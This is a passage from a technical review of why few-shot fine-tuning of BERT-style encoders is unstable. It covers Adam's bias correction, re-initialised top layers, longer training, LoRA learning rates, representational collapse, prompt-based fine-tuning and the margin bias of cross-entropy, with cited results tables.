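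Mosbach and colleagues found the same benefit on RTE for BERT and ALBERT, and a smaller one for RoBERTa. RoBERTa probably benefits less because its settings use 0.98 instead of 0.999, which makes v catch up much faster and keeps r_t from rising above 1.6.

Neither study traces, update by update, how an oversized step leads to vanishing gradients. The gradient measurements come from single runs and only describe the failures. The optimiser experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one thing and the failures largely went away.

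Later work on pre-training supports the view that Adam's bias correction matters because it changes the size of the early steps. *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025) describes the correction as a hidden warm-up and tests it on a language model with 160 million weights. With an explicit warm-up and a well-chosen learning rate, the model did equally well with or without the correction. With a fixed learning rate and the default constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the model did worse without it. The default correction makes the first update smaller, but with both constants at 0.95 it makes that update 4.5 times larger, and at a fixed learning rate it then slightly worsened the best result. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) also found that the effect of dropping the correction fades as pre-training goes on. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples ends before the effect can fade.

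### Fresh top layers and longer training

Zhang and colleagues found two further causes of trouble, and tested both with the correction already in place. One was that the top layers of BERT may be too specialised in the pre-training tasks to be a good starting point for a new one. They therefore replaced the pre-trained weights with small random ones in the layer that produces the text summary and in the top one to six layers, choosing the number of top layers on validation data.

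The other was the number of updates. Three passes over the training data had become standard for datasets of every size, so they tried between 200 and 3,200 updates, again choosing the number on validation data. The table shows average test scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds, with 1,000 training examples. Scores are accuracy, except for MRPC (F1) and CoLA (Matthews correlation), here multiplied by 100.

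| Task | Three passes | Three passes, new top layers | Longer training | Longer training, new top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| MRPC | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| QNLI | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 ± 1.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| CoLA | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 47.6 ± 1.8 | 48.8 ± 1.4 | 48.4 ± 2.1 |

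On MNLI, with 96 updates, re-initialising the top layers raised accuracy by 14 points and cut the spread between runs to a seventh. Zhang and colleagues found that the top layers' weights moved less from their starting values when re-initialised, so fine-tuning had less to change. Re-initialising too many layers is harmful because the lower layers hold general knowledge of language, and re-initialising ten made those lower layers move more.

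Longer training gave much the same benefit as new top layers, and combining them usually helped only a little more. Given enough updates, longer training can even make up for the missing correction in Adam. The starting point was weak, as the MRPC row shows. Always answering "same" scores 81.2 on that test set, and BERT scored slightly lower after three passes through 1,000 examples, even with corrected Adam.

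Mosbach and colleagues found a simpler recipe. They kept the learning rate at 0.00002 with a warm-up over the first tenth of training, turned the correction on, and trained for 20 passes instead of 3. Their main table compares this recipe with the original settings and with Mixout, an earlier remedy, giving the average validation score over 25 seeds with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
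|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
| 20 passes with bias correction | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The spread on CoLA fell from 25.6 to 1.8. The original figure is roughly what would result if a quarter of the runs scored zero and the rest scored 62. On RTE the spread fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, which understates the change. The original runs averaged below 53%, the score from always guessing the more common class, so most of them had failed. Their spread was small because the failed runs had similar scores.

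The recipe gives steady results but not always the highest ones. On RTE, the best of the 25 Mixout runs reached 74.4%, while the recipe's best run reached 71.1%.

Training for twenty passes need not cause overfitting. Mosbach and colleagues checked 450 models fine-tuned on RTE and found that validation accuracy did not drop even where the training loss had reached 0.00001. This fits the theory of how cross-entropy affects the decision boundary late in training. The remaining variation is between runs that have all learned the training set.

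### Older remedies after the correction

Before 2020, researchers had proposed several ways to steady fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues retested four of them with corrected Adam.

At every update, Mixout resets each weight to its pre-trained value with a fixed probability. This keeps the model close to its starting point, and Mixout's developers meant it to prevent forgetting. Weight decay towards the pre-trained weights has a similar aim. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, whereas this version moves each weight a small fraction of the way back to its pre-trained value.

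Layer-wise learning rates are meant to protect the general knowledge in the lower layers. The top layer gets the full rate, and each layer below it gets a fixed fraction of the rate above. With a fraction of 0.9, the lowest of BERT's 24 layers trains at about 9% of the top layer's rate. Unlike the other methods, intermediate-task training uses more data. It fine-tunes the model on a large labelled dataset, here MNLI, before fine-tuning it on the small one.

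Most of the gains were small once the correction was in place. On MRPC, ordinary fine-tuning with corrected Adam scored 90.8 ± 1.3, Mixout 90.4 ± 1.4, decay towards the pre-trained weights 90.8 ± 1.3 and layer-wise rates 91.3 ± 1.1. In Mosbach and colleagues' results, Mixout had beaten the original settings by 3.8 points on MRPC and 14.4 on RTE. The two studies used different splits of the data, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but it is clear enough that the gains shrink with the correction. Methods that hold the weights near their starting values limit the damage from oversized early updates, so they help much less when the updates are the right size.

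Intermediate-task training still helped. It raised RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%, far more than any other method. RTE is nearly the same task as MNLI, so it is the task most likely to benefit. The gains were smaller on MRPC (1.0 point), CoLA (0.9) and STS-B (0.2).

### Failures that remain, and the smallest training sets

Corrected Adam does not prevent every failure. Zhang and colleagues also used it to fine-tune several newer models with their developers' published settings. RoBERTa averaged 78.2% on RTE with a standard deviation of 12.1 points, even though it trained for 2,036 updates, or about 13 passes through the training data. Three or four failures in 20 runs would produce roughly those numbers. Using new top layers reduced the standard deviation to 1.4 points and raised the average to 83.5%. For ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, the standard deviation on CoLA was 20.4 points,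 about what two complete failures in 20 runs would produce, and it was still 20.1 points with new top layers.

Neither study went below 1,000 training examples, so their advice does not directly apply to 20 or 100. With 20 examples and batches of 16, three passes through the data give 6 updates, and the 20 passes that Mosbach and colleagues recommend give 40, with a warm-up of 4. Without bias correction, all 40 updates would be three to seven times too large. Even with bias correction, 40 updates may be too few for the lower layers to start learning, since the gradients in the successful RTE run took about 70 updates to start growing.

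The obvious remedy is to train for more passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues found that the best number of passes differs between tasks, and advised tuning it. They tuned it on validation sets of 139 to 1,000 labelled examples, which someone with 20 labels does not have. The SciTail result also suggests that a longer run would fix the failures but not the accuracy.

### Current libraries and larger models

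The missing step is no longer a common problem. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the standard version of Adam always applies both corrections. Hugging Face's widely used training software now defaults to that version with a linear warm-up schedule, according to *Optimizers and schedulers*. Hugging Face's own earlier version, described in *Optimizer*, applied the correction by default but let users turn it off. Zhang and colleagues date the change of default to July 2019, so papers from around that time may have used either version, depending on the software and its date.

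Some runs still fail with the current defaults. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* used a 2023 release of the Hugging Face software, mostly with default settings, so the correction was almost certainly on when it found a very wide spread on RTE and a 12.8-point spread on COPA (a task about choosing the likelier cause or effect).

For LoRA, the main danger is a learning rate that is too high. Alderete and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder with 400 million weights at six learning rates, with five seeds at each. They used AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at a constant rate, with no warm-up. LoRA scored between 86.3% and 86.9% in validation at an eighth to a half of its usual rate of 0.0002, 83.6% at that rate, and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the learning rate, and still reached 83.2% at five times its usual rate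 of 0.00002.

At the usual learning rates, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. All of them still learned the task, since even the worst scored 77.7% and guessing would score 50%. Cutting LoRA's learning rate to a quarter reduced the standard deviation of its scores from 2.0 points to 0.65. With 29,095 training examples, this setting is much easier than few-shot classification, so the sensitivity to the learning rate is probably at least as great with fewer labels.

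*MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Turkish encoder with 149 million weights collapsed on its version of CoLA, which has 7,916 training examples, at a learning rate of 0.001 with no warm-up. The developers attribute this to a mismatch with pre-training, which used a similar learning rate but batches 128 times larger. Of the seven configurations they tried, the gentlest and shortest training gave the best result. That conflicts with the advice to train for longer, but this model differs from BERT in a relevant way. BERT's pre-training includes a separate task for the summary vector at the start of the text, and newer encoders of this type skip that task.

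The starting values of LoRA's added matrices can also cause failure. By default, one matrix in each pair starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pre-trained model. In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025), runs on SST-2 reached the lowest loss from that start and from small random values, but large random values led to a bad local minimum. This minimum resembles the valley that trapped BERT's failed runs, although the researchers had to choose an unusual starting point to reach it.

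LoRA can also underfit simply because the added matrices are too small. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model to translate questions into database queries. Over three seeds, full fine-tuning got 70.3% of the queries exactly right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. LoRA with the smallest matrices got 31.3% right, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

Large decoders, the kind of model behind chatbots, seem to fail less often. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports little variation across three seeds in its LoRA experiments. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study, the weak run failed only partially, since all three runs still reasoned in Greek at about the same length.

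Llama-2 is the clearest case of collapse in a large decoder. With 40% of its labels flipped, it collapsed under one seed and lost 11% under another. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* suggests that this much noise puts training near a tipping point, where the starting weights and the order of the data decide the outcome.

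## Why models that fit the same examples differ on new ones

Longer training and a corrected optimiser prevent most failed runs, but scores still vary between the remaining runs. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with almost the same training loss can have noticeably different validation accuracy. Fitting the training examples perfectly does not determine how a model will handle new texts, especially when there are only 20 examples.

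For a text with features h, a two-class prediction depends only on the gap between the two class scores, d · h, where d is the difference between the two rows of the head. In the larger BERT, d has 1,024 numbers, so fixing the gap on each of 20 training texts gives 20 equations with 1,024 unknowns. Unless one text's features are a weighted sum of the others', these equations have a solution for any set of gaps, including gaps that fit 20 wrong labels. There are also 1,004 independent directions in which d can move without changing any training prediction, and such a move can change predictions on new texts. The encoder's 340 million weights add far more freedom. The labels therefore allow many fits, and the one a run reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the optimiser.

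Some of the spread in test scores is noise from the test set, because two equally good models get different items wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs on MRPC for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. The 15% of its runs that did best on validation data beat the average run by only 0.09 points on test data. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality, though some of them may have been failed runs.

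### Different shortcuts behind the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on all 393,000 MNLI examples, changing only the head's starting weights and the data order. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's validation set. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the validation examples, and 66% of the examples were labelled correctly in all 100 runs.

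They then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI, but it fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. The next table shows accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong answer, for which guessing would score 50%.

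| HANS pairs on which shared words mislead | Lowest run | Highest run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No run had really learned the grammar, since even the highest overall score was only just above chance. But some runs relied on the shortcut almost completely and others much less, and their MNLI scores did not reflect this difference.

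McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are equally easy to reach, so small random differences decide which one a run finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later result that supports this. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that runs that did well on these pairs lie in a separate basin of the training loss from runs that did badly. Both basins have a low loss, unlike the valley that trapped BERT's failed runs, so minimising the loss does not favour the better one.

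MNLI has 393,000 training examples, so more of the same kind would probably not help. McCoy and colleagues recommend training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, or models with stronger built-in biases about grammar. The problem is likely to be worse with 20 labelled examples, because many more rules fit 20 examples than fit 393,000.

### How a random head can damage good features

The first gradient that reaches the encoder points along the random rows of the new head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this could do lasting damage. They analyse a simple network that turns an input x into features Bx and then into a prediction v · Bx, where B stands for the encoder and v for the head. With squared error, the gradient on B for one example is

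2 · (prediction − target) · v xᵀ

Because of the factor xᵀ, training changes the features B computes for the training inputs but not for inputs orthogonal to them. All inputs share the same head, which adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

In a small example, the input has two numbers and the network has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v to give the prediction. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only needs v = 1. The single training input is (1, 0) with target 1, and the head starts at v = 0. Training the head alone brings v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. When all the weights train together in tiny steps, b₁ and v both grow, and b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops once v · b₁ = 1, at about b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The model now fits its training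 example perfectly, but b₂ is still 1, so it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the new input (0, 1).

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pre-trained features are good and the whole network is fine-tuned, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a fixed level throughout training, so stopping early cannot bring it below that level. The level rises with the distance between the head's starting weights and the ideal ones. They propose training the head first with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network.

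They tested the remedy on image classifiers, using training sets of about 20,000 to over a million images. The table gives average accuracy on new images similar to the training images and on ten test sets that differ from them, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Method | Same kind of images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
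| Train the head, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On one dataset, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the gap is small for a theory in which some features do not move at all. The remedy, training the head first, had a much clearer effect and cut both movements to about 0.001.

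None of these experiments used text or few labels. The argument should apply more strongly to text with few labels, because 20 examples span very few directions and most new texts will lie largely outside them. Kumar and colleagues point out that a very small training set may not cover even the kind of data it was drawn from. They cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues in which training only the head could beat full fine-tuning when there were very few examples, although full fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets when there were more than 30 examples per class.

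Zhang and colleagues improved few-sample fine-tuning of BERT by re-initialising the top encoder layers with random weights. This doesn't fit easily with the theory that gradients passed through random weights damage pre-trained features, because it puts more random weights between the loss and those features. Either some random gradients do little harm to the lower layers, or the original top layers were bad enough that replacing them helped more than the random gradients hurt.

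The proof assumes squared error, so the damage does not depend on cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the features also points along the head's rows. Changing the loss but keeping the random head would therefore not fix this problem.

### Features that collapse onto one task

Fine-tuning may also discard information that the encoder learned in pre-training. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, call this representational collapse, which they define as the degradation of generally useful features during fine-tuning. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze the encoder and trained a new linear layer on it for each of six other GLUE tasks. The distance that the features move would be a poor measure, since adding a constant to every feature moves them all without losing information. Of the methods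 they compared, ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst features for all six tasks. When they fine-tuned one model on SST-2, QNLI, a question-matching task and RTE in turn, its features also became less useful for SST-2.

The remedy builds on an earlier method. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that discourages the model from changing its prediction when its input changes slightly:

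loss + λ · average over i of max ℓ_s(f(x̃_i), f(x_i)), with x̃_i within a distance ε of x_i

Here x_i is the list of word vectors that enters the encoder for text i, f gives the class probabilities, and ε is tiny (0.00001). The function ℓ_s measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

ℓ_s(P, Q) = Σ_k (p_k − q_k) · log(p_k / q_k)

If a slight change to the input moves the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the penalty is 0.081 before multiplying by λ. This penalty does not depend on the labels. A second penalty applies the same measure to the model's predictions before and after an update, to prevent sudden changes.

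On the smaller BERT, SMART raised accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2% and the Matthews correlation on CoLA from 54.7 to 59.1 (multiplied by 100). The gains were much smaller on the large datasets, 1.1 points on MNLI and 0.1 on SST-2. Removing the first penalty lowered the RTE score only to 70.8, and removing the second did not lower it, so either penalty alone gave nearly the whole gain on RTE. Jiang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for these scores.

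They also used very small training sets to compare plain BERT with an encoder that had already trained on several labelled tasks. With 23 examples from SciTail, plain BERT scored 51.2%, the other encoder 81.9%, and that encoder with SMART 82.3%. With 549 examples from a similar dataset, the scores were 52.5%, 82.1% and 82.7%. Training on the extra tasks raised the scores by about 30 points, and SMART's penalties added about half a point.

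Aghajanyan and colleagues simplified SMART by replacing the search for the worst small change with random noise. Their method takes about a third more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART takes at least twice as much. An optional step limits how strongly the head can amplify its input. Over ten seeds, random noise raised the median score from 89.1 to 91.2 on MRPC and from 68.4 to 70.6 on CoLA, but lowered it from 96.9 to 96.2 on SST-2. The baseline already included Adam's bias correction and longer training, so the gains are in addition to any from those fixes.

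These results do not prove that collapse causes poor generalisation. A user who only wants to classify film reviews loses nothing if the features become useless for other tasks. The penalty also makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, which alone could explain the gains. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) gives somewhat more direct evidence, because its method penalises changes to the features themselves, except for certain permitted kinds. This preserved the features better and improved fine-tuning. However, according to the paper, the success of fresh top layers suggests that preserving features is not always desirable near the top of the network.

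### What the stability theory proves

Researchers have also tried to prove when fine-tuning will be stable. Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, ask how far the final weights move if one example is missing from the training set. This measures sensitivity to the choice of examples, and a change of random seed is a different matter. Let A(S) be the weights after training on a set S of n examples, and A(Sⁱ) the weights after training without example i. Their bound for fine-tuning the whole model is

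E‖A(Sⁱ) − A(S)‖ ≤ √(2L‖w_0 − w_*‖ / β) / (n · ((1 − μ/β)^(−1/4) − 1))

The pre-trained weights are w_0 and the best weights are w_*. L limits how steeply the loss can change with the weights, and β and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss around w_*.

The bound is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so going from 20 to 1,000 makes it 50 times smaller. A smoother loss or a shorter distance from the pre-trained weights also lowers the bound, but only at a square-root rate, so halving the distance reduces it by 29%. This fits the idea behind SMART and methods that keep the weights near their starting values.

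The proof relies on strong assumptions, though. It needs the loss to be exactly zero at w_*, which cross-entropy reaches only with infinite logits. It also replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation around w_* and assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, which makes w_* the only best solution nearby. But when a model with millions of weights is trained on twenty examples, the weights can move in many directions without increasing the loss. The theorem assumes there are no such directions, even though they are why few-shot fits differ so much.

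Fu and colleagues' second theorem avoids this problem by freezing the encoder and training only the head, on features that a straight boundary can separate. It covers losses such as cross-entropy, under which the head's weights grow without limit, by considering only the direction of those weights. The bound has two terms. The first is proportional to log(log t) / log t, where t is the number of updates, and the second falls roughly as 1/√n and is smaller when the margin is larger. Because log(log t) / log t falls only from 0.33 at 100 updates to 0.24 at 10,000, the first term can hardly explain why twenty passes through the data work so much better than three. The gradient and warm-up measurements from BERT explain that better.

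### The same loss without the random head

The explanations so far add something to ordinary fine-tuning or change the order of its steps. Another set of experiments removes the random head and keeps the cross-entropy loss. In prompt-based fine-tuning, a template turns each text into a sentence with a gap. After "No reason to watch it." comes "It was", followed by the gap, and the model's own word-prediction layer scores "great" against "terrible". Each class k has a label word, and its logit is

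z_k = w_(word k) · h_gap

This is the usual formula for a logit, except that h_gap is the encoder's output at the gap and w_(word k) is the row learned for the label word during pre-training. The softmax then runs over the label words. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, the number of new random weights falls from 2,048 to zero.

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, compared the two methods on RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class and a validation set of the same size. They repeated each experiment on five random draws of examples and tuned the settings for each draw. The table gives the average score with the standard deviation in brackets. The second column shows the prompted model without fine-tuning. SNLI is a dataset similar to MNLI.

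| Task | Prompt, no training | Random head | Word-prediction layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.6 | 81.4 (3.8) | 92.7 (0.9) |
| MNLI | 50.8 | 45.8 (6.4) | 68.3 (2.3) |
| SNLI | 49.5 | 48.4 (4.8) | 77.2 (3.7) |
| QNLI | 50.8 | 60.2 (6.5) | 64.5 (4.2) |
| RTE | 51.3 | 54.4 (3.9) | 69.1 (3.6) |
| MRPC (F1) | 61.9 | 76.6 (2.5) | 74.5 (5.3) |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) | 2.0 | 33.9 (14.3) | 9.3 (7.3) |

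On SST-2, fine-tuning with a random head on 32 labelled examples gave a worse classifier than using the prompt with no examples. Across all 14 classification tasks in the study, the word-prediction layer had the higher average on 11 and the smaller spread on 10. Five draws give only a rough estimate of spread, but the drop in spread from 3.8 to 0.9 on SST-2 is hard to attribute to chance.

Prompting did not beat a random head on every task. On MRPC, neither method beat the score of 81.2 that comes from always answering "same". On CoLA, the random head did much better on average, though its scores varied very widely. Gao and colleagues suggest that ungrammatical sentences are unlike anything in the model's pre-training, so its predictions for the missing word are of little use in judging them. Prompting's advantage also shrinks with more data, and on SNLI the random head had caught up by about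 256 examples per class.

Prompting changes several things at once, including the information the template gives the model about the task and the position in the text that the features come from. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues held both fixed by keeping the SST-2 template and changing only the label words, which changes only the output layer's initial weights.

| Word for positive / word for negative | Accuracy (standard deviation) |
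|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 (0.9) |
| good / bad | 92.5 (1.0) |
| cat / dog | 91.5 (1.4) |
| dog / cat | 86.2 (5.4) |
| terrible / great | 83.2 (6.9) |
| Random head, no template | 81.4 (3.8) |

Swapping the label words between classes lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and increased the spread between draws more than sevenfold, with the same model, template, examples and loss. This is close to a direct test of the claim that a badly placed head does lasting damage, and the result supports it well. The swapped words still did slightly better than the random head, so the template probably helps a little too.

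Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, made a similar comparison with training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset. They also used RoBERTa-large, and trained it for at least 250 updates at a low learning rate, as Mosbach and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had recommended. The 1,892 runs covered MNLI and seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. They expressed the benefit of prompting as a number of training examples. If the model with a random head needs 400 examples to reach 70% accuracy and the prompted model needs 120, the prompt is worth 280 examples at that level. They averaged this difference over all the accuracy levels that both methods reach.

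They also replaced the label words with random first names, which have trained weights but no connection to the task. The table shows how many extra examples the random head needs to match each version. A negative number means the random head did better.

| Task | Meaningful label words | Random first names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
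| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (implication, 250 examples) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

On MNLI the names worked nearly as well as real label words, because the model had enough data to learn what they stood for. On the small datasets RTE and CB, most of the benefit came from using words with the right meaning. With few labels, performance therefore depends heavily on whether the output layer's initial weights suit the task.

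Le Scao and Rush compared the best of four runs at each training-set size, so their curves give little evidence of whether prompting reduces the spread between runs. They found that scores usually varied more between random seeds than between reasonable prompts. Gao and colleagues also describe the variance of their prompted models as high. Prompting makes a good fit more likely, but results still vary between runs.

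Both methods in these comparisons minimise cross-entropy, yet the same encoder's scores can differ by 11 to 29 points between them on SST-2, MNLI, SNLI and RTE. Cross-entropy therefore cannot be the main reason ordinary few-shot fine-tuning does poorly on those tasks. Neither study varied the loss, so a better one might still help, with or without a prompt. But an experiment that changes the loss and keeps the randomly initialised head starts from a weak baseline, and part of any gain may come from compensating for that head.

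Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Uddin and colleagues' gradient-free classifier, which also uses the encoder's outputs for prompts, did almost exactly as well on SST-2 as the prompted model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on the same number of examples. On this task, changing the encoder seems to add almost nothing once the output layer is well chosen.

Large decoders do not need a new head, because their output layer already scores every word and a label can be the next word. This may partly explain why LoRA on a large Qwen model did much better than a fine-tuned encoder in Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison. The models also differ in size and pre-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the head.

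Removing the classification head does not remove the instability either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Qwen model generated its answers as text, and one of its three runs still scored far below the other two. Part of the gap came from missing answer lines, a failure that a classifier with a fixed set of classes cannot have.

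## Where cross-entropy puts the decision boundary

Many decision boundaries fit the same few training texts, and the loss may help determine which one a run reaches. Gunel and colleagues argued that cross-entropy leads to boundaries with poor margins. Researchers have proved nearly the opposite for a classifier trained long enough on fixed features, but fine-tuning BERT differs from that setting in several ways.

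### What the margin is

A vertical line runs down the middle of a page. Two positive texts lie one unit to its right, at heights 1 and −0.5, and two negative texts lie one unit to its left, at heights −1 and 0.5. The line separates the classes, and its margin, the distance to the nearest training point, is 1. If the line leans 14 degrees to the left, it still separates the classes, but its margin falls to 0.85.

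For a two-class head, the margin is

margin = min_i y_i · (d · h_i) / ‖d‖

Here h_i is the feature vector of text i, y_i is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and d is again the difference between the two rows of the head. Because the formula divides by the length of d, larger weights alone do not increase the margin.

A larger margin should help because new texts resemble the training texts without matching them. A new text gets the same label as a training text whenever their features differ by less than the margin. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) gives a more general guarantee. It assumes that no feature vector is longer than 1 and that some boundary separates all possible texts, not only the training texts, with margin γ. After enough training on n examples, the error rate on new texts is then at most about 1/(γ²n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

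With 20 examples, a margin of 0.5 gives an error-rate bound of 0.2. A margin of 0.1 gives a bound of 5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so a large margin could explain how a classifier with 1,024 features can learn from 20 texts.

### Slow progress towards the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier on fixed features that some boundary can separate perfectly. With 20 texts and 1,024 features, such a boundary nearly always exists. They proved that plain gradient descent on cross-entropy makes d grow without limit while its direction approaches that of the largest-margin boundary. After t updates,

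d(t) = d* · ln t + r(t)

where d* points in the largest-margin direction and the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The remainder's share of d therefore shrinks only as 1/ln t, and so does the shortfall in the margin. The training loss falls much faster, as 1/t.

The four texts on the page show how slow this is. If d starts at zero and the learning rate is 1, the first update already classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 0.85. For large t, the formula gives d ≈ (ln t − 0.06, 0.46). The second number should be zero for the widest margin, but it stays near 0.46 and only matters less as the first number grows.

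| Updates t | 1/ln t | Training loss | Margin (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.964 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.000001 | 0.983 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.000000001 | 0.989 |

A thousand times more training cuts the loss to a thousandth but only halves the shortfall in the margin.

This happens because each example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p_y, which is close to exp(−g) when the gap g between the correct logit and the other one is large. A text with a gap of 5 therefore has a gradient about 150 times as large as a text with a gap of 10. Once d has doubled in length, the gaps are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Soon only the texts nearest the boundary have much effect, and these texts determine the widest margin.

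Their pull also weakens as the gap g grows. If g grows at a rate of exp(−g), then g grows as ln t, where t is the number of updates, and the loss, exp(−g), falls as 1/t. Raising the gap from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many updates as reaching 5.

The result holds for more than two classes. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that it holds for any constant learning rate, even one so large that the loss rises and falls during training.

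*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared a broad family of losses that keep falling as the gap grows. With a fixed learning rate, losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, widen the margin fastest. Losses with much heavier tails never reach the widest margin.

Dividing each step by the size of the gradient helps more, because the shortfall then shrinks as ln t / √t. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after a million updates is 0.014, compared with 0.072 for ordinary steps. After a thousand updates, however, it is 0.22, which is larger than the 0.145 for ordinary steps.

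The limit also does not depend on the starting weights, so differences between random heads should eventually disappear, but with few labels this takes a long time. Each update adds a combination of the training texts' feature vectors to d, so with 20 texts, plain gradient descent never changes the part of d that lies in the 1,004 directions perpendicular to those vectors. For the larger BERT's usual random head, that part has length about 0.9. If training has brought the rest of d to length 5, the random part still tilts the boundary by about 10 degrees.

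### Stopping early and training on

A run that stops when its training loss is small has therefore not reached the widest margin. Training can still improve the classifier after the loss is close to zero. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
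|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As d grows, the model becomes more confident about every example, so the loss keeps rising on the new examples it gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop. The fine-tuned BERT models that kept their accuracy at a training loss of 0.00001 are consistent with this. However, the last 3,600 passes gained only 0.2 percentage points, so very long training may not be worth the extra computation.

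A classifier can do well without getting close to the widest margin. Shamir proved that most training points get a decent margin much earlier. For example, if the largest possible margin is 0.5 and the training time (roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate) is 400, at least 90% of the training points lie at least a quarter of the largest margin from the boundary. The bound on the error for new examples stops improving once the training time passes the number of examples, which happens very early with 20 cleanly separable texts.

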